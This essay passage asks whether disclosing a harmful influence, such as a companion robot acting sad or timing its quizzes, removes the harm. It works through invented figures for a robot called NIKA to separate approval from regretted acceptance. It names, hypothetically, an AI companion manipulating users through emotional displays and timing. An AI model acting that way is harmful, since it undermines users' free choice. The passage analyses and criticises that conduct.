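Neither result comes from a robot, and a default on a form puts much less pressure on people than a companion robot that acts sad at home. But the results suggest that critics of hidden influence can't assume that disclosing a harmful influence would fix it. People may carry on as before because they approve of the influence, because they didn't take in the notice, or because they noticed it and couldn't resist, and the acceptance rate alone can't distinguish these cases.

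To tell these cases apart, NIKA's makers would have to measure more than acceptance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 users accept a quiz when the robot says nothing about its timing, and 57 out of another 100 accept after it explains why it has come now. The company first checks that the second group understood the explanation. A week later, it asks the 57 whether they are glad that NIKA came when it did. If 50 of them are, the timing suits them and the company had no need to hide it. If only 20 are, the timing is still getting people to accept quizzes they regret, even though they understood the explanation. The company should then change when the robot comes, because a clearer explanation would not make those users less likely to accept.
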